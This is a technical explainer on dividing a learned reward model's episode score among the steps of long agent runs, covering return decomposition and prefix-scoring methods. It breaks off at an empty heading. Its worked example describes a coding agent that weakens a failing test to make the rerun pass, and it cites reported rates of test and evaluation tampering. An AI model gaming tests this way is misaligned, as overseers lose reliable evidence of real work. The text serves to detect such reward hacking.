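# Attributing a learned reward to specific moments in long agent behaviour

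## What does it mean for a learned reward to value one moment of an episode?

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. In a game, the reward can be the points scored. For most useful work, nobody can write down such a rule, so developers train a second model, called a learned reward or reward model, on examples of human or automatic judgement and use its output as the reward. This model often gives a single score to work that took hundreds of steps, and the score alone does not show which steps contributed to it. Step attribution assigns each step a share of the score. This is useful partly because a share in the wrong place may reveal a fault in the learned reward.

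### Agents, episodes and returns

The learner is the agent, and whatever it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The rule that picks its actions is its policy. One complete run, from first observation to last action, is an episode, often called a "trajectory" or "rollout". OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of an online introduction to the field, defines the return as the cumulative reward over an episode. This can be a plain sum, or a sum in which a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training language models from human feedback usually sets γ to 1 because the training optimises the completed answer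 as a unit.

The value function V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect from a state s, meaning a full description of the situation, if it carries on with policy π. The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent first takes a particular action a. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a coding agent partway through a task has a 40% chance of succeeding, which rises to 60% once it opens the right file. Opening that file has an advantage of 0.2. The advantage depends on the agent as well as the step, since an agent that could not understand the file would gain nothing by opening it.

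When the agent is a language model, its steps are large. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) counts each complete model response as one action, whether it contains reasoning, a tool call or a final answer. The tool's output is the observation that follows. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of methods for dividing credit, Zhang (2026) gives episode lengths of 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). With only one score at the end, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

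### From preferences to a number

Some rewards come from a verifier, a program such as a test suite that applies fixed rules. A learned reward has to get its standards from data, and the classic recipe uses comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. A neural network assigned a reward r̂ to every step, and the researchers assumed that the chance of preferring clip 1 depends on the summed rewards R₁ and R₂ of the two clips:

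$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise −log P for the choices people made.

The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Adding the same constant to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. More important here, moving some reward from one step of a clip to another step of the same clip changes neither the sum nor the loss on that comparison. Only other comparisons, with clips that contain one of the two steps but not the other, can constrain how the reward is divided between them. So even a model that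 outputs a reward for every step may have learned those rewards from totals.

Reward models for language usually take a prompt and a full answer and produce one score from the model's internal state at the last token, rather than a reward for each step. The Bradley-Terry loss is the same, except that the score for the whole answer replaces each sum of per-step rewards. No value inside such a model is labelled as the reward for a given step, so anyone who wants that figure has to derive it.

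In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) present a reward model for coding agents that gives each whole episode one score. The model reads the full transcript of an attempt to fix a software issue and answers yes or no to whether the attempt succeeded. The score, between 0 and 1, is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They trained it on attempts labelled by running tests, without preference pairs. Part of the motivation was that a test suite returns only pass or fail, so it cannot distinguish between two passing attempts. The model is useful for judging whole episodes. When it chose the best of several attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the share of tasks solved on a standard benchmark rose from 67.0% to 74.6%.

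The alternative is to train on judgements of single steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people read solutions to mathematics problems and mark each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if ambiguous. They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A model trained on these labels, called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for the whole solution is the product of those probabilities.

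However, a score at each step does not necessarily evaluate that step. An outcome reward model produces a probability at every token, but it is trained with every token labelled by whether the final answer was correct, so it learns to predict how likely the answer is to turn out correct. A value function also gives a number at every step, which forecasts the remaining return under the current policy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, distinguishes credit assignment, which derives the step signal afterwards from an outcome, from process reward models, which learn it directly from step labels. Attributing a whole-transcript model's reward to individual steps is a form of credit assignment in this sense.

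### A six-step example

Suppose a coding agent takes six steps while trying to fix a bug, and a reward model that scores whole transcripts gives the attempt a score from 0 to 1. Applying the model to the transcript as it stood after each step gives a running score.

| Step | What the agent does | Score so far |
|---|---|---|
| – | (prompt alone) | 0.10 |
| 1 | Reads the issue | 0.10 |
| 2 | Runs the tests | 0.15 |
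| 3 | Writes a partial fix | 0.35 |
| 4 | Weakens a failing test | 0.40 |
| 5 | Reruns the tests; all pass | 0.85 |
| 6 | Writes a summary | 0.90 |

A second, honest episode on the same task repairs the bug properly and scores 0.92. The reward model ranks this episode above the first by 0.02, so it would pass a check that only compares rankings. But an agent that learns from this reward still gets 0.90, nearly full marks, for spoiling the test. If spoiling tests is easier than fixing bugs, losing 0.02 is a weak deterrent.

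*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated review of coding episodes by one of the team's models, which found tampering with tests in 3.69% of episodes and tampering with the surrounding evaluation machinery in 8.25%. The reward came from a verifier that checked whether the final code passed its tests and had no access to the steps the agent took to get there. Episodes with altered tests passed less often than episodes overall (47% against 60%), but those that passed still received the reward. A learned reward that takes the transcript as input has access to the tampering step, but it may not give that step the right weight.

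### Response, cause and approval

"Which step earned the score?" can mean three different things, and the example gives a different answer to each.

It can mean asking which steps the reward model responds to. This treats the episode as a fixed text and examines only how the score depends on its parts. In the table, the score barely moves while the agent reads the issue and runs the tests, and it jumps most when the passing test output appears at step 5. A model may respond to something quite different from what its designers intended. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained networks to predict the reward in Atari games from screen images, then blurred one region of the image at a time to see where the prediction changed most. In Breakout it was around the ball. In Seaquest it was around the score display, which records points but plays no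 part in winning them. The digits change at the moment the game awards a point, so the network could predict the reward by detecting that change.

It can also mean identifying which steps caused the final score. Rerunning the tests changed no code. The tests passed because the agent had weakened one of them at step 4, so on one reading step 4 caused the score, but much depends on what the agent would have done instead. If it had left the test alone, the rerun would have shown a failure, and the agent might have given up with a low score or gone back and finished the fix for a high one. Zhang defines the causal credit of a step as the expected difference in return between the action taken and a stated alternative, when both start from the same restored situation and continue with the same policy, scoring and treatment of chance. Changing the alternative or the policy that continues the episode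 therefore changes the quantity being estimated rather than improving the estimate.

It can also be a question about which steps a competent person would approve of after reading the record. Lightman and colleagues had labellers answer this question for mathematics. In the coding example, a reviewer would accept the first three steps, perhaps noting that the fix was incomplete, and reject the fourth.

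Cause and approval are especially easy to confuse because a common shortcut for labelling steps treats them as the same. A model finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the step is labelled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. But the outcome also depends on the model, since a strong one can recover from a bad step and a weak one can fail after a good one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled 860,000 solutions this way, then relabelled them by asking a language model whether each step was correct. They trained a process reward model on each set of labels and tested both on finding the first mistake in a solution, using F1, which here balances catching mistakes against not flagging sound solutions. Labels based on later success gave an average F1 of 40.1, and direct judgements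 of correctness gave 46.5. Human labels on a different and much smaller set of about 264,000 gave 56.5. A step's likelihood of leading to success is related to whether it is a good step, but a model trained to predict that likelihood is a poorer judge of whether the step is good.

### When response and approval disagree

A reward is misspecified when it gives high scores to behaviour its designers did not want, or low scores to what they did want. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward only on clips from the beginning of training and never updated it. Some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, and kept up the same volley endlessly. Earning a high reward by exploiting such a fault instead of doing the task is usually called reward hacking.

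The learned reward is supposed to stand in for a person's judgement, and training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever raises the score. If the score rises where an informed person would lower it, we can identify a specific point at which the reward departs from that judgement. This happens twice in the example. At step 4 the score rises by 0.05, where a reviewer would want it to drop sharply. At step 5 the agent reruns the tests, which is fine in itself, but someone who had just watched it weaken one of them would give the clean result no weight. The reward model gives that result more weight than any other event in the episode. Reviewers therefore need to see the earlier steps when deciding whether they approve of a step, because they would approve of step 5 if they saw it on its own.

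Mismatches involving cause are weaker evidence that the reward is faulty. A good reward's score should change when evidence arrives, which is often later than the action that produced it, so a reward may be working correctly even if its score jumps at the test results rather than at the fix. A bad step can also contribute to a high score without any fault in the reward, if the mistake happened to lead the agent to a real repair.

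Even a disagreement between response and approval only suggests a fault. Michaud and colleagues studied a small grid world in which the agent should earn 1 for reaching a goal block. The reward they trained had in effect learned to give 0 while a goal block is visible and 1 when none is (an agent standing on the goal hides it). When they erased the goal from the picture by hand, the output was close to 1 though the agent had not reached the goal. Yet agents trained on this reward did almost as well at the real task as agents trained on the true one, even in a second world with two goals, where the learned reward's outputs were badly off. They point out that the fault would be disastrous in a world containing an object that deletes the goals. The harm depends on whether the agent can reach a situation where following the wrong rule leads it away from the real task, which the coding agent can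 do with one edit to a test file.

Human judgments of individual steps can also be wrong, because judging actions takes more understanding than judging results. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) gives the example of chip design, where power use and area are easy to measure but approving each layout decision takes detailed expertise. A reviewer may reject a good step because it is unfamiliar, in which case the reward model may be right. The paper also warns against taking reassurance from mathematics, where a bad step usually spoils the answer, so outcomes and human approval tend to agree. In other tasks, an undesirable step can improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

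## How does return decomposition divide an episode's score among its steps?

Return decomposition turns an episode's single score into a reward for each step. It fits a model that predicts the episode's return from its sequence of steps, then divides that prediction among the steps. Researchers developed it to help agents learn faster. They worked mostly with games and simulated robots, whose rewards come from fixed rules, and withheld the reward until the episode ended. The same arithmetic applies to a learned reward, but a division that speeds up training may not be precise enough to locate a fault.

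### Why late rewards slow learning

To choose well, an agent needs to know the value Q^π(s, a) of each action. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) analysed how a late reward affects the two usual ways of estimating this value.

Monte Carlo estimation estimates an action's value by averaging the returns of all the episodes in which the agent took it. The average is accurate given enough episodes, but each return also reflects everything that happened after the action. If a coding agent opens the right file at turn 3 and then takes forty more turns, the score depends on all forty, and it takes many episodes to average out their effects.

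Temporal-difference learning moves the estimate for each step towards the estimate for the next one. A reward at the end of an episode therefore changes the estimate for the last step first, then the estimate for the step before it in a later episode, and so on backwards. The first update to reach an action i steps before the end is α^(i+1) times the reward, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and an action five steps from the end, that is a millionth of the reward. Eligibility traces pass reward back over many steps at once, but the signal still shrinks by a factor of (γλ)^k over k steps, where γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, about 0.003% of the signal remains after 100 steps.

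The paper's example is a person who repairs pocket watches and must decide whether a certain brand is worth repairing. The sale price is known, but the costs of repair and delivery are not. Some delivery costs, such as packing, depend on the brand, while others depend on things like the weather, which delays every shipment. Averaging total costs over many sales would eventually give the answer, but it is quicker to learn from past deliveries what bad weather costs and subtract it. This leaves a much less noisy figure for the brand.

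### Prediction first, division second

RUDDER generalizes that subtraction by turning the problem into regression. A network trains on completed episodes and their returns, learning to predict the return from the whole sequence. Contribution analysis then splits the prediction among the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider three ways of doing this analysis.

The simplest uses prefix differences. Let F(x₁:ₜ) be the predicted return of the whole episode given only its first t steps. The share of step t is

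$$h_t = F(x_{1:t}) - F(x_{1:t-1})$$

and the prediction before any step, F(∅), is a constant that belongs to no step. For this to work, F has to predict the final return at every point and not only at the end. If the network minimises squared error, its best possible prediction is the expected return given the steps so far, so h_t measures how far step t moved the expectation.

Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input x̃ (all zeros, say), moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and adds up how strongly each component affects the output along the way:

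$$F(x) - F(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\tilde{x} + u(x-\tilde{x})\big)\,du$$

Each term of the sum is one component's share. In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over a modest number of points on the line.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the network's output and works back one layer at a time, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it in proportion to what they contributed. Each split preserves the total, so the inputs' shares add up to the output. For a recurrent network that only adds to its memory, a step's share is the amount it wrote to memory, divided by the total amount written, times the output.

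These procedures can assign different credit even in a simple case. Suppose fixing a bug requires two edits, and F is the product of two inputs, each 1 if the agent made that edit and 0 if not. Integrated gradients gives each edit 0.5. Prefix differences, with the missing edit set to 0, give the first edit 0 and the second 1. If F instead forecasts the outcome, the first edit's credit is the chance it creates that the second will follow.

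The RUDDER team prefers prefix differences for two reasons. With the other two procedures, a step's share depends on what came after it, so the same action in the same situation earns different amounts in different episodes, which adds noise to training. Also, consecutive predictions use nearly the same information, so much of their error cancels when one is subtracted from the other. He, Shi and colleagues (2026) give a third reason in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, although they are criticising language-model judges that read complete records. A step's score that takes account of later actions and the outcome no longer measures the effect of that step given the history up to that point. They expect such scores to drift towards later steps.

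The choice of predictor matters too. If the true expectation stays at 0.40 for ten steps while the predictions vary between 0.37 and 0.43, the differences between successive predictions will show gains and losses of up to 0.06 even though the expected return hasn't changed. RUDDER therefore uses an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory that persists from step to step. Its prediction tends to stay the same unless a step adds something new to the memory, whereas a network that evaluates each state separately makes a new error each time. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) includes a small reimplementation for a watch-repair task. Its LSTM has 16 hidden units and reads eight numbers per step, including whether the watch has been repaired and its brand. The training loss combines the prediction error at the last step with the error at every earlier prefix, weighted by 0.5. A final rescaling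 brings the sum of the step rewards close to the true return.

### The six-step example

The middle column below shows the result of the subtraction for the running scores of the coding agent that weakened a test. The right-hand column comes from a hypothetical scorer that predicts at step 4 that the weakened test will pass, and so reaches 0.85 one step sooner.

| Step | What the agent does | Prefix difference | With earlier recognition |
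|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the issue | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Runs the tests | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Writes a partial fix | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | Weakens a failing test | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Reruns the tests; all pass | 0.45 | 0 |
| 6 | Writes a summary | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both columns add up to 0.80, which is the final score of 0.90 minus the 0.10 that the prompt alone received. They have to, because every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

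$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[F(x_{1:t}) - F(x_{1:t-1})\big] = F(x_{1:T}) - F(\varnothing)$$

The two scorers reward the same behaviour equally, yet a reviewer looking for the fault would find it at once in the right-hand column and could miss it in the middle one. (Whether the running score of a model trained on complete transcripts is a forecast at all is a separate problem.)

The steps' shares can add up to the episode's score and still be wrong individually. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) spells out the arithmetic for agents that hold conversations. Each turn receives the change in a quantity Φ, called a potential, which is zero at the start and end of the conversation. The last turn also receives the conversation's reward R, so it ends up with R minus the credit already given to earlier turns. The shares therefore add up to R whatever values Φ takes in between.

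The identity also holds when the reward is not itself a sum over steps. *Turns Matter* (2026), which concerns models that respond to streaming video, keeps the agent's actions up to step t, replaces all later ones with silence, and scores the result as a complete episode. The differences between successive scores still add up exactly, even when the scorer penalises repetition through a ratio that no single turn determines. However, a step's share is now its effect when only silence follows, so an action that only prepares for a later one may receive no credit.

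### What makes a redistribution optimal

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every step, the expected sum of the rewards still to come is zero. An agent then has no delayed consequences to estimate. For a given policy π and a reward that originally arrived only at the end, they prove that this holds exactly when

$$\bar{r}_t = Q^{\pi}_{\text{late}}(z_t)-Q^{\pi}_{\text{late}}(z_{t-1})$$

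Here z_t is the pair of state s_t and action a_t. On the left, r̄_t is the expected redistributed reward for action a_t, given z_t and z_{t−1}. On the right, Q_late is the action value in the original problem, where the reward comes late. The first term is the expected return in that problem after the agent takes a_t in state s_t and then follows π. The second term is the same expectation one step earlier, so the reward for a step is the change in expected return since the previous step.

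This is because an expectation already includes every foreseeable change. If a 40% chance of success were sure to become 60% at the next step, it would already be 60%. Future changes therefore average out to zero, which is the definition of optimal. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step's reward is the change in the probability of success, so good actions get positive rewards and bad ones get negative rewards. If a key opens a treasure room, for example, much of the reward moves from reaching the treasure to picking up the key.

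A further theorem explains the gain in speed. Under an optimal redistribution, the average immediate reward for an action equals its original action value minus a quantity that is the same for every action in a given state. The agent can therefore rank the actions in that state by their average immediate rewards and ignore the rest of the episode.

The difference on the right-hand side contains more than the merit of an action. Adding and subtracting the state value V^π(s_t) splits it in two:

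$$\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{late}}(z_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\big]+\big[V^{\pi}(s_t)-Q^{\pi}_{\text{late}}(z_{t-1})\big]$$

The first bracket is the advantage of the action. The second is the surprise in the observation that arrived just before it, which the agent may not have controlled. The exact position of the cut therefore matters. RUDDER cuts between an action and its result, while the table above cuts after the result. Under RUDDER's cut, the test output would count towards step 6, and the harmless summary would receive most of the 0.45.

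"Optimal" here means easy to learn from under one particular policy, and a different policy would produce different shares. It does not mean that the reward is good. The same paper proves that any redistribution, even a clumsy one, leaves the best policies unchanged if it preserves the total of every episode. This result also holds when the reward is faulty, for example when an agent that spoils a test still receives a total of 0.90, split into six parts.

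Because real predictors are imperfect, the step rewards need a correction to add up to the actual return. Suppose the prediction for the coding episode ends at 0.90 but a hidden test suite returns 0. RUDDER adds −0.90 as an extra reward after the last step. In some experiments the researchers instead spread the error evenly, which here would subtract 0.15 from every step, including the reading of the issue. Spreading the error still gives the correct total, but for inspecting individual steps it is better to list the error separately.

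### When later states absorb the credit

A network that predicts returns can ignore the actions that earned them if a later state contains enough information to predict the return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining away problem. It arises because, in the standard formalism, the reward can depend only on the current state and action, so when a reward arrives at the end, the final state must record everything earlier that affects it. In the coding example, a closing summary that reports passing tests could also let the network predict the return without using the earlier actions.

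The remedy is to give the network the difference Δ between each state-action pair and the one before it, instead of the states themselves. If the agent picks up a key at step 12, the change appears only at step 12, so the network must store the event then or lose it. The argument requires the differences to be statistically independent of one another, since otherwise a later one could still carry information about an earlier one. It also assumes that the last state alone does not reveal the return.

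These assumptions are strong, and the Atari experiments already relax them by giving the network the pixel differences between two consecutive frames together with the current frame, which can contain traces of the past. Transcripts of language-model agents fit the assumptions even less well. Even if the network receives only the new text at each step, that text often describes earlier events. The test output at step 5 is evidence about the edit at step 4, and the summary at step 6 restates both. The paper also acknowledges that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences (the Atari runs cut episodes into chunks of 500 frames) and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

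### Fitting the step rewards directly

One can also skip the forecast and fit a reward for each step, requiring only that the rewards add up to the score. The usual objective is least squares:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat{r}_{\theta}(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here τ is an episode, R(τ) its score and r̂ a network, with parameters θ, that sees one state and action at a time. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) treats the case of a small environment, where r̂ is just a table. Each episode becomes a row of counts showing how often each state-action pair occurred, and its score is a noisy observation of those counts multiplied by the unknown rewards. This is ordinary linear regression, and with a small penalty λ on large rewards it has a closed solution:

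$$\hat{r} = (D^{\top}D+\lambda I)^{-1}D^{\top}y$$

The matrix D holds the rows of counts, y holds the scores and I is the identity matrix. If one episode consists of steps A and B and scores 1.0, while another consists of A alone and scores 0.2, the regression can estimate B's value at about 0.8. If A and B always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their values, and the penalty leads to an even split.

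Least squares estimates where the score accrued, while RUDDER estimates where the predicted final score changed. Suppose a robot reliably runs one metre per step for 100 steps and its final score equals the distance. Least squares aims to give every step a reward of 1. A perfect forecast is 100 from the start and never changes, so the differences between successive prefixes give every later step 0. Both methods' rewards add up to 100, but a fault can be visible in one set and not in the other.

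*Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing* (2020) proposes a method called IRCR that hardly divides the score at all. It credits a state-action pair with the average return of all past episodes in which the pair occurred:

$$\hat{r}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\mid (s,a)\in\tau\right]$$

Suppose the two coding episodes, which scored 0.90 and 0.92, share their opening steps. Those steps each get 0.91, the average of the two scores, while weakening the test gets 0.90 and the honest repair gets 0.92. With thousands of episodes and a few recurring actions, such averages can separate good actions from bad. In large environments exact repeats are rare, and the version for continuous control estimates the average from a single episode, so every step of that episode gets the same normalised score.

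Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, connect the two approaches. They saw two problems with plain least squares. Computing the loss for one episode means evaluating every step in it, which takes a lot of computation when episodes are long. There are also far fewer scores than steps, so many different sets of step rewards can fit the scores equally well, including some that are useless for training. Their method draws a random subset of K steps from an episode of length T, multiplies the sum of their predicted rewards by T/K, and compares the result with the episode's score. On average over subsets, the scaled sum equals the sum over all T steps.

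Single subsets can be far off, and the squared error punishes that. With K = 2 and the prefix differences from the table, steps 3 and 5 give 3 × 0.65 = 1.95, while steps 1 and 2 give 0.15. The researchers prove that the new loss equals the least-squares loss plus, for each episode, the penalty

$$T^2\cdot \mathrm{Var}(\hat{r})\cdot\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

where Var(r̂) is the variance of the step rewards within the episode. For the six differences in the middle column it comes to 0.86 when K = 1, 0.34 when K = 2 and nothing when K = 6. An even split costs nothing for any K. Using all the steps gives back plain least squares, and K = 1 gives uniform redistribution, in which each pair receives the average of R/T over the episodes that contain it.

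Ren and colleagues regard this smoothing as a benefit because it discourages erratic solutions. But it can make faults harder to find, because it penalizes a model for assigning the score to one decisive step, such as an edit to a test file. If a single step truly accounts for the whole score R of a 100-step episode, a model that assigns all of R to that step incurs a penalty of 9R² with K = 10, while a model that predicts zero for every step has an error of only R².

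*Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) assumes a milder form of smoothness. The rewards of neighbouring steps are correlated in several simulated-robot tasks, and the method represents this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which nearby points have related values. This assumption suits a running robot, which moves smoothly, but may not suit an agent that reads a file and then deletes it.

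### Cutting an episode in two

Per-step fitting has another weakness. Since r̂ sees one state and action at a time, it cannot tell whether an edit to a test came before or after a real repair unless the state records it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, keep the sequence and ask less of the division. Their method, Diaster, trains a recurrent network G to score stretches of an episode so that, for any cutting point c, the scores of the two parts add up to the whole:

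$$G(x_{1:c})+G(x_{c+1:T})\approx R(\tau)$$

An empty stretch scores zero. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw an episode from the stored ones and a cutting point at random.
2. Adjust G to reduce the squared gap between the sum of the two parts and the episode's score.
3. Compute the difference between the score of the stretch that includes the step after the cut and the score of the stretch that stops just before it.
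4. Train a second network to predict that difference from the state and action of that step alone.
5. Use the second network's output as the reward for training the agent.

An episode of T steps can be cut at about T points, which gives about T training examples, whereas least squares gets one. The differences in the third step add up by the same cancellation as in RUDDER, but they are differences between scores rather than forecasts. The first part's score must leave the rest of the return to the second part, and it does not explicitly account for what the agent is likely to do next. The fourth step averages over the different histories that can lead to the same state. The resulting rewards match the original return only on average across episodes, and the average depends on the policy that produced the histories. The raw differences from the third step are more informative for auditing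 a particular episode because they still depend on what happened before.

### Language models as part of the method

Work from 2025 and 2026 brings language models into the decomposition, at first as a source of knowledge about the task. Qu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Reward*, argue that a single final number hides several considerations, such as progress, cost and safety, and that a network has trouble untangling them from raw states. Their system, LaRe, gives GPT-4o a description of the task and of the state variables and has it write a program φ that turns each state and action into a short list of relevant factors. The model drafts several programs and combines them into an improved one. The system then runs that program on random states and returns any error messages until it executes. After that comes ordinary least squares, with the factors in place of the raw state:

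$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\Big(R(\tau)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{\psi}\big(\phi(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big)^2\right]$$

Fewer inputs mean fewer ways to fit the scores by accident, and the researchers derive a tighter error bound for the estimated rewards. The bound assumes that the factors contain everything the true reward depends on, but the automatic check establishes only that the program runs. If the factors for a coding agent included "edited a file" but not "edited a test", f would receive the same inputs for steps 3 and 4 of the example and give them identical rewards. A person can read the list of factors and notice what is missing, which nobody can do with the memory of an LSTM. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (2026) extends the idea to tasks with stages. A vision-language model predicts which subgoal the agent is pursuing, and the factors describe progress towards that subgoal instead of the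 whole task.

*RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2026) applies RUDDER's theorem to the written reasoning of language models. The score comes from a verifier that checks the final answer, mostly in mathematics, and not from a learned reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, spreads that score evenly over all the tokens of an attempt. RREDCoT instead divides it among segments of the reasoning, using the reasoning model itself as the return predictor, with no separate LSTM.

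The procedure first splits the text at markers such as line breaks. It then merges neighbouring segments where the model assigned high probability to the text that came next, until a chosen number of segments remains. After each segment, it computes the probability that the model would give the correct answer if it answered now, and the probability that it would continue with a known reference solution. A segment's share is the change in the first probability plus the change in the second. The model only processes existing text, so the procedure doesn't sample new continuations, but the training runs still needed 1.5 to 2 times the computation of runs without redistribution.

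The shares must sum to 1 to preserve the return. The main experiment divides each share by the sum of all the shares' absolute values, so the results sum to 1 only if none is negative. For example, shares of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.4 would sum to 0.8. A second version, which uses the model's own answers as the reference, applies a function that makes every share positive. The shares then sum to 1, but no segment can count against the result.

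The reference solution ties the shares to the task, but it is also the main restriction. If a problem has several quite different solutions, good progress towards one may look like no progress when the reference is another. The researchers accept that the estimates could then be meaningless, but they consider this rare in mathematics. It is likely to be common in long agent tasks, where two competent engineers may fix the same bug in different files. These tasks also often use a learned reward precisely because no reference solution exists.

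## How can step values be read from a reward model that scores whole transcripts?

A separate return predictor would add errors of its own, so someone inspecting an existing reward model may prefer to take step values from the model's internal calculations or from its scores on altered versions of the transcript. Most of these methods come from work on chat models, where the episode is one answer and each step is a single token. Their inventors mainly wanted faster training, so they mostly tested whether training improved rather than whether the step values were right.

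### From transcript to score

A language model splits the transcript into tokens and represents each one as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. Many layers of the network then update these vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention adds to a token's vector a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Most current language models use causal attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and from earlier tokens. The last token's vector can therefore draw on the whole transcript, and a small final component, the scoring head, turns it into the reward:

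$$R(x,y) = w^{\top}h_T + b$$

Here x is the prompt, y is everything after it, h_T is the last token's final vector, and w and b are learned numbers.

The vector at an earlier position t does not depend on anything after t, so applying the head there gives the score the model would have produced if the transcript had stopped at t. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) relies on this property in process reward models, which score a marker inserted after each step. One pass through the network scores every prefix. A model like SWE-RM, which answers a yes-or-no question about the transcript, would need a separate run for each prefix because the question has to come after the text.

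### Scoring every prefix

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, apply the existing head at every token and give each token the change in score:

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

This is the prefix difference, with the reward model itself in place of a return predictor. The value of a longer step, such as a command and its output, is the sum of its tokens' credits. For the coding agent that weakened a test, these sums equal the prefix differences already calculated, which were 0.05 for the tampering and 0.45 for the rerun that passed.

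The procedure needs no training and almost no extra computation, since the reward model has already computed all the vectors. The equations and pseudo-code in the original RED paper reuse the reward model's existing head. Zhang's survey describes RED differently, as a separate linear probe trained on the reward model's internal vectors to predict each token's contribution.

The weakness is that the head learned to score complete texts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on full texts can assign any value to partial ones. Its example is a model that outputs zero until the last token and the correct score there, which fits the preference data perfectly. A coding reward model with the same defect could score every prefix at 0.10 and the finished transcript at 0.90, and RED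 would then credit the closing summary with the whole 0.80 increase.

The theorem shows only that the training data leave prefix scores undetermined. A real network might still generalise sensibly, so the size of the problem has to be measured. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, took pairs of chat answers in which people had preferred one, cut both to the same length and scored the openings. The reward model gave the preferred answer's opening the higher score in 57% of pairs when the openings were 5 tokens long and 60% when they were 50 tokens long, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

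Those figures overstate the failure somewhat, because the better answer does not always have the better opening. When Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 judge the openings themselves, in place of people, reward models agreed with them more than 65% of the time at every length. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for one reward model on 50 prompts from the same dataset, where the correlation between partial and final scores rose steadily as the answers grew.

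But a good correlation between scores is weaker support for RED than it looks. Successive prefixes share almost all their text, so both their scores can correlate well with the final score even when the small difference between them is mostly noise. The correlation is also bound to rise somewhat as the prefix grows, because a nearly complete answer is almost the same text that receives the final score. These tests also used only chat answers. A prefix of a long agent transcript may resemble an attempt that the agent abandoned, so the closing summary could raise the score just by making the transcript look finished.

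One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues assume that a prefix of a preferred answer is also preferred, and train on a separate comparison at each length. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores reflects the probability that an answer starting with the first prefix beats an answer starting with the second. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proves that a model trained this way can rank a prefix of the best possible answer below another prefix, if most answers in the dataset that share the best answer's prefix continue it badly.

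That is a defect when choosing what to write next, but it is how a forecast of what usually follows should behave. The more basic problem for an audit is that retraining on prefixes produces a different reward model, whose step values may not describe the one used to train the agent.

### Dividing the score by attention

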